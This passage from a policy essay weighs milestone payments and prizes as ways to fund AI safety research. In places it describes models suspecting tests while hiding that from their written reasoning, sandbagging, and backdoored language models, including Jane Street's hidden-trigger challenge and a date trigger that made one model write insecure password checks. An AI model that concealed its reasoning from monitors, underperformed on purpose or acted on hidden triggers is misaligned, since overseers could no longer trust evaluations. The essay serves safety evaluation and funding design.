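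Evaluators can partly address the problem of models recognizing tests. AISI built a testing environment that imitates a coding agent working at an AI company, and models considered whether they were being tested much less often there than in Petri's standard setting. When working with larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made a model more aware of being tested, and a milestone could include the same condition. But evaluators usually detect suspicion by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. A model that still suspected a test but stopped writing this down would appear to have met the condition.

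### Benchmarks that measure something else

Another problem is that some safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general ability and with the computing used in training. A company could then present an ordinary improvement in its models as progress on safety, which is what "safetywashing" means.

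This is another form of the additionality problem in fusion investment. If a benchmark score rises whenever a company trains a larger model, a payment for a higher score rewards something the company was going to do anyway. A funder could correct for this by holding capability fixed. Chen and colleagues did something close to this when they measured each small model before and after half an hour of training and gave it no stronger model to learn from. A company's new flagship model has no such baseline. A funder could compare it with other models of similar ability, but would need many of them to estimate what score to expect from ability alone.

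*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyzed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models, using a statistical method that models the properties of each question. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse requests, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. If each benchmark had its own milestone, a funder could therefore pay a team several times for changing the same factor.

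More is not obviously better on every factor, either. A model that refuses every request is strict but useless. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model refuse harmless requests more often. A milestone for refusals would need a similar limit.

In the same study, about ten well-chosen questions gave nearly as much information as the full set for several benchmarks, and cut the cost of testing by 97 to 99 percent. The method could also detect simple forms of sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can or would do. An outside funder with a small budget could therefore afford to test a model often. But ten questions are easy to train on if they leak, so the funder would need a large stock of questions and would have to keep them secret.

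### Are imperfect measures worth paying for?

AI companies improve their models quickly partly because they can give AI agents scored tasks. frmsaul argues that safety research needs more tasks of this kind to keep pace. Because the results are easy to check, even an AI system that nobody fully trusts could do the work. Human researchers would then have more time for problems that have no score, such as figuring out how an AI system might cause a disaster or which measures deserve attention.

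The results on the ten failures support part of this. Training against several imperfect benchmarks improved behavior on tests the agents had never seen, so the benchmarks were measuring something real. A funder that waited for a perfect measure before paying would have missed these cheap improvements.

The main argument against paying for such results is that they may create unwarranted confidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues, describes two ways a plan to have AI do alignment research could go wrong without any sabotage. The researchers might fail to find a solution and know it, or they might produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, leading developers to go ahead with a system they wrongly believe is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that much alignment work is vague and hard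 to supervise, and that errors in it are likely to be systematic. They are writing about research done by AI, but approved milestones could mislead a company or a government in the same way when people do the work.

Paying for measured results could also draw people away from unmeasured work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the right bonus for a measured task shrinks as that task takes more time from unmeasured ones, and it can reach zero. Safety research has few experienced people, so the loss could be large. But AI labor is getting cheaper, and if agents at $4 an hour do most of the measured work, it takes little of human researchers' time beyond the hours they spend writing tests and checking results. Cheap AI labor also weakens the case for generous payments, since a team doesn't need a large reward to do inexpensive work.

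The disagreement depends mostly on whether fixing known failures in today's models makes unknown failures in later ones less likely. If most failures share causes, such as training that rewards pleasing answers over true ones, fixes should carry over. But the worst failure may be new, or may appear only in a system able to hide it, and then today's scores are probably weak evidence about it. The transfer to models 4.7 times as large is some evidence that fixes carry over, but those models were small and the failures were the same ones.

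Chen and colleagues suggest research that would test this directly. A forecaster, probably an AI model, would study one generation of models and predict which new or rare failures will appear in the next. A funder could turn the idea into a milestone by asking a team to submit predictions, with probabilities, before a new model comes out, and paying the team according to their accuracy. The team couldn't design the test to suit itself, because the model being tested wouldn't exist when the team made its predictions. The team might wait a year or more for payment, and if the new model hid a failure, a prediction that there was none would be scored as correct.

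## Who would pay, who would judge and who could take part in a program for AI safety?

No government is known to have funded AI safety research through a program like NASA's cargo program. Governments have given grants with milestones, and charities and companies have run contests.

### Grants that come with milestones

The closest thing to a milestone program for AI safety is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute opened in July 2025. Universities, nonprofits and companies could apply, whereas only for-profit companies could lead a fusion application. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 of them, and 60 won grants. New funders, including OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million, helped raise the budget from £15 million to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project.

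Grantees receive payment monthly in arrears, on condition that they report on their milestones, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. The guidance sets no fixed price for a result. Staff check whether a project has achieved all its agreed outcomes when they review the final report, after most of the money has been paid.

Monthly payment greatly reduces the money a small group needs in hand. If an average project lasts 18 months, it costs £25,000 a month, and its team needs perhaps £50,000 to cover a month's work and the wait for payment. If the institute paid in two installments nine months apart, the team would need £225,000. The guidance also allows one advance payment in exceptional circumstances. The UK government promised up to £5 million in Amazon cloud computing credits too, which work like an advance because a team can use them before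 it has any results.

Researchers could not count on a second round, though. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the grants, it said the next round would open that summer. It later wrote on its program page, *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British government funder, changed course more sharply. Its Safeguarded AI program was building tools for proving mathematically that an AI system's actions are safe, and planned to develop specialized AI systems that could use those tools. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 Programme Solicitation Call* (2025) offered one organization an £18 million grant to develop these systems, with a deadline of October 1, 2025. ARIA had already paid a handful of teams to develop proposals.

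Shortly before applications closed, ARIA dropped the competition. David Dalrymple, who ran the program, explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He expected many of the capabilities he had planned to pay for to "come online soon by default" because ordinary AI models were improving so fast. He also thought ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant. The program put its effort into the tools instead, with a mathematically verified firewall as a possible first demonstration. In 2026 it changed leaders, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a further shift toward applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics.

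ARIA noticed the additionality problem before it spent the £18 million. If it had signed five-year, fixed-price agreements in 2024, it might still be paying for work that AI companies were about to do anyway. But the applicants lost the time they had put into their proposals, and with milestone payments they could also have lost a year of their own spending. An AI safety program would therefore need short phases and terms for stopping early. If a funder cancels a milestone because progress in the field has made it obsolete, the funder could pay for the work already done.

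The United States has the legal tools for a milestone program. The fusion program uses a type of agreement called an other transaction, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, requires anyone who asks for one to submit a list of milestones. Each milestone needs a description, completion criteria, a due date and a payment, according to DARPA's *Other Transaction Agreements*.

A bill in Congress would instead have the National Science Foundation award prizes of at least $1 million per contest, according to the Office of Senator Cory Booker's *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026). Most of the proposed subjects are uses of AI, in fields such as health and energy, but the list also includes explainability. The foundation would have to publish targets, success metrics and a way of validating results for each contest. Senator Booker introduced the bill in February 2026, and congress.wiki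 listed no further progress that spring.

Private funders mostly give ordinary grants. The AI Safety Fund has more than $10 million from leading AI developers and charities. In *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024), it asked applicants for a timeline with well-defined milestones. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, offered grants that could reach $5 million or more, according to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*.

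### Contests for ideas

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a contest in early 2022 on a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge. The problem is how to train a model to answer simple questions honestly when it knows the answer. For every training method they had found, the center's researchers could describe a situation in which the model would give a wrong answer even though it knew the right one.

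The Alignment Research Center ran a contest for proposals in AI safety research. According to its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal won if it survived every counterexample the center had published, so that the center would have to think of a new one. Such a proposal earned $5,000, and an especially promising idea could earn up to $50,000. The center received 197 proposals and spent $274,000 on 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000.

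This is a clever way to define partial progress on an unsolved problem, and a milestone program could copy it. But the center both judged the entries and supplied the counterexamples, and it admitted that the rules weren't "fully precise". The requirements also changed during the contest, since later entrants had to beat any new counterexample the center posted. According to the forum post *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, the contest existed mostly to find researchers the center might hire. The $274,000 was therefore partly a recruiting budget, and it would be unfair to judge it by the number of problems solved.

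An earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, ran from 2017 to 2019 and received 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds. Alignment Forum's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* lists two bottlenecks, a lack of prestige and the time the contest took from its organizers.

Larger prizes might not have solved either problem. In 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research group, looked briefly at a prize of up to $1 billion. It guessed that a reasonably successful contest would attract about 175,000 hours of research, so a $1 billion prize would cost about $5,700 an hour. A $100 million prize would probably have attracted nearly as much work. The main obstacle was finding a question that was worth the money and whose answer outsiders could recognize.

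Payment after the work also depends on the funder still existing when the work is done. In September 2022 the Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund closed. Researchers who are paid after the work are in effect lending to the funder, so a private funder should put the full sum in escrow at the start.

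### Who would buy the result?

SpaceX could show its investors a NASA contract for cargo flights, but much of AI safety research has no comparable buyer. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* calls basic work in the field "a global public good" and argues that companies have weaker reasons to fund it than to improve their products.

Cost sharing would be hard to extend to nonprofits that do AI safety research. A fusion company pays more than half the cost of a milestone because it hopes to own something valuable afterwards. A nonprofit that finds a better way to detect deception by AI models will probably publish it, and then everyone can use it for free. The milestone payment to a nonprofit would therefore have to cover the full cost of the work, plus something for the risk of failure.

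Some kinds of safety work have possible customers. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, a post from July 2026, suggests an advance market commitment for devices that would let a data center run AI models but not train new ones. Governments might buy such devices to check that everyone was keeping an agreement to limit training. Delaney considers this verification hardware the most promising subject for a prize because its buyers could specify it in detail. If the device still has to be invented, the vaccine experience suggests that a promise to buy it would do little to speed up the research. Delaney also suggests a prize for a working prototype, which fits that stage better.

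Operators of power grids and water systems might buy ARIA's verified firewall, since those systems now use the internet for connections that once had their own wires. The US military is another possible customer. A commenter on *AICRAFT*, a LessWrong post about DARPA-funded alignment research, argued that the military has the budget to solve alignment and an incentive to do so, because it cannot deploy systems that pursue hidden objectives. But some researchers don't want to work for the military, so a program with the Pentagon as its only customer would lose them.

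The AI companies are the most obvious customers, since they want models that behave as intended. But they spend billions of dollars a year on computing, so an award of $15 million, the most Commonwealth could receive in the first phase, would hardly affect their budgets. It would probably pay for research they were already doing. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* points out that the leading companies have access to models and computing power that independent researchers often lack. The companies that need the money least would therefore win many of the awards in an open competition.

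It would be better to let the large companies take part for $0, as the Energy Department offered to do in fusion, and save the money for everyone else. They would still get an independent verdict on their work. Safety research on the largest models happens mainly inside these companies, so excluding them would leave out much of the field. But a company that could withdraw quietly after a bad result would publish only good ones, so it should have to agree beforehand to publish the verdict either way. Whether companies would accept that probably depends on whether regulators and customers ask for it.

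### Who would judge?

Judges need AI companies' cooperation to test the companies' models, and some would need their money too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are among the funders of the Alignment Project, whose guidance lets each funder score applications by its own criteria. A separate expert panel also assesses the applications, and there is no sign that any company has improperly influenced a decision. Still, researchers have a reason to avoid projects that might embarrass a funder.

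The Senate bill has a better rule, under which the National Science Foundation could accept money from companies for a contest but could not consider that support when choosing winners. The AI Safety Fund promises not to disqualify applicants for criticizing its funders.

Access to models is harder to protect, because a judge who publishes a harsh result this year may need the company's permission to test its next model. Before the work starts, the program could sign a contract that guarantees access to named model versions for a set period and gives the company no say over the conclusions. Judges need no permission to test models that anyone can download, but the results may not hold for the strongest private models.

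AI companies will soon have outside auditors anyway. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *AISN #83*). It is a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as self-regulation. The companies have until December 31 to hire auditors, before the control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord is nonbinding, but Illinois has made audits compulsory, and large developers of advanced AI will need an independent one every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

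Auditors could do a useful part of the verification in a milestone program, since their usual work is checking that a company did what it claims. They could confirm that the tested model is the one the company sells, that nobody saw the test questions beforehand, and that the company reported every attempt and not just the best one. Researchers would need to judge whether a new idea about deception is any good.

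Auditors have conflicts of interest too. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells assessments of this kind, asks who will audit the auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm would benefit from stricter accreditation, but the question is fair. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* similarly objects that the status of "trusted partners", created by an executive order on AI, has no established criteria. It recommends using federally funded research centers as assessors. In a milestone program, the funder should choose and pay the auditor, and should avoid firms that earn much of their income from the company they are checking.

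Judges may also disagree about what counts as safety. Schmidt Sciences' *SAFE AI Research Agenda* (2024) acknowledges that there is "no universally agreed-upon set of safety properties". Combining rival views in one panel would produce compromises that nobody believes in. A funder could instead set up several small panels, each with its own budget and published definition of success. One might pay for better behavior on unseen tests, another for explaining what happens inside a model, and a third for proofs about the software around it.

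Teams would tend to apply to the panel with the easiest standard. Publishing the standards would make that visible, and the funder could move money away from a panel whose approved results did not hold up. It could also pay people to look for flaws in the definitions. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, did something similar in 2023, when it awarded first prizes of $50,000 for essays that challenged its views on AI (Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Outsiders should judge such a contest because, as the Future Fund had recognized, entrants might doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on a cause would admit to a mistake.

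### Sealed answers

Planted flaws, like the hidden objective in Anthropic's study, leave judges less to decide. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street published three language models with hidden behaviors and offered the public a $50,000 prize for finding the inputs that triggered them. About 15 people solved a smaller warm-up model, three solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two, according to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*.

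One contestant had already claimed success on all three models in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026). The organizers could check this claim against a definite answer. If the models had contained accidental flaws that nobody had described beforehand, there might have been no way to check it.

Organizers can prove that they haven't changed the answer by publishing a digital fingerprint of it at the start. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the answer, but it would no longer match if they altered a word. In *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, the organizers promised to publish their answer so that it could be checked against a commitment made in advance. They also reported that existing detection tools missed the behavior hidden in the altered model, and that a couple of the tools rated a clean model as more suspicious.

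Jane Street's contest exposed two problems that a milestone would have to avoid. One is that contestants found real but unplanted flaws. In tushard's tests, the first large model normally wrote a login check that compared passwords in scrambled form, but when its instructions included the words "Current year: 2025." it compared them in plain text, which is insecure. The planted trigger was a grid from the mathematical Game of Life, so the discovery earned nothing. A real auditor should report such a flaw, and a program could pay a small fixed sum for any unplanted flaw that reviewers can reproduce.

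The other problem is that a contestant can sometimes find a planted behavior by looking for signs that it was planted. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how a contestant compared the first model's internal numbers with those of the public model it was built from. The changes favored the letter O and the period, the symbols used to draw the grid, and another AI model then guessed the game. This method requires a clean copy of the model, which may not exist when a company's own training has given the model a bad objective.

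### An illustrative agreement

The table uses invented figures to show how a funder might pay a nonprofit to develop a method for finding planted objectives. Its columns are similar to DARPA's, except that the team's estimated cost replaces the cost share, since the team covers none of the cost.

| Milestone | Completion criteria | Month due | Payment | Team's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit plan | Written plan, including what the method cannot detect | 1, paid at signing | $100,000 | $50,000 |
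| Practice round | Team audits four models, then learns the answers. Reviewers rerun its code and get the same results | 5 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Sealed test | Team judges whether each of 20 models has a planted objective and gets at least 15 right | 9 | $300,000 | $250,000 |
| Replication | A second team uses the published method on 20 new models and gets at least 14 right | 13 | $150,000 | $100,000 |
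| Challenge period | Nobody has shown that the method relies on traces of the planting | 19 | $50,000 | None |
| Total | | | $800,000 | $600,000 |

An auditor paid by the funder would choose at random which models get an objective, keep the answer key, and give the other models similar but harmless training so that they don't stand out. The team could submit its answers only once and could not use the original model for comparison.

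With this schedule, the team never has to put in more than $200,000 of its own money. If the funder paid nothing until the sealed test, the team would have to put in $500,000. A team that judges 80 percent of models correctly would receive about $665,000 on average and spend about $580,000. This assumes that the second team is right 75 percent of the time and that the method has a 90 percent chance of surviving the challenge period. But a good team that fails the sealed test through bad luck loses $200,000. Some nonprofits couldn't afford that loss even with the advance, so the funder might have to pay them monthly until the test.

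The early payments would also go to a team with a worthless method, which would almost certainly fail the sealed test but would already have collected $300,000. The funder could require three right answers out of four in the practice round. That would stop 69 percent of teams that guess, but also 18 percent of teams that are right 80 percent of the time. An agreement that protects honest teams from bad luck will always pay some bad ones, so the early payments are effectively a grant. Choosing recipients as carefully as for any other grant would probably work better than a stricter practice round.

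The replication payment makes shortcuts less attractive. In the earlier invented example, a team paid 16 for work costing 12, with nothing else to gain, would choose a shortcut if it had more than a 24 percent chance of passing. Suppose the funder holds back half the money until the result is replicated, and replication confirms 90 percent of real successes but only 20 percent of approved shortcuts. The funder would have to raise the total from 16 to about 16.8 to keep the real work equally profitable. The shortcut would then need a 38 percent chance of passing the first review, so the reviewers could be less strict and would reject fewer honest results.

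Replication delays the final payments by months, which hurts the poorest teams most. But Delaney points out that competitors for a prize keep their methods secret and waste effort repeating one another's work, and replication solves this problem because the team can't earn the last $200,000 unless it publishes. ARC Prize (2026), an AI capabilities contest unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, uses a similar incentive. It awarded $37,500 to the best open-source entries midway through its 2026 competition.

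During the challenge period, anyone could earn money by refuting the method. If a challenger showed that it worked only by detecting traces of the planting, the team would lose its last $50,000 and the challenger would receive perhaps $25,000 of it. The reward has to be smaller than the team's loss, because otherwise a team that knew its method was flawed could recover the money by asking a friend to refute it. A small reward won't interest experienced researchers with better-paid work, but it may be enough for graduate students.

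The test might cost more than the research. Jane Street's organizers apparently used 20,000 hours of graphics processor time to prepare their three large models, according to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. The agreement needs 44 models, which would cost about $880,000 at the same rate and an assumed price of $3 an hour. Smaller models would be much cheaper, though less like the systems people worry about. Several teams could also take the same test if nobody learned the answers until every team had submitted. With five teams, the cost would fall to about $176,000 each.

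The auditors hired under the White House accord could also take the test, without payment. This would be one of the few ways to answer Desai's question, because a firm that can't find an objective someone planted is unlikely to find one that nobody intended.
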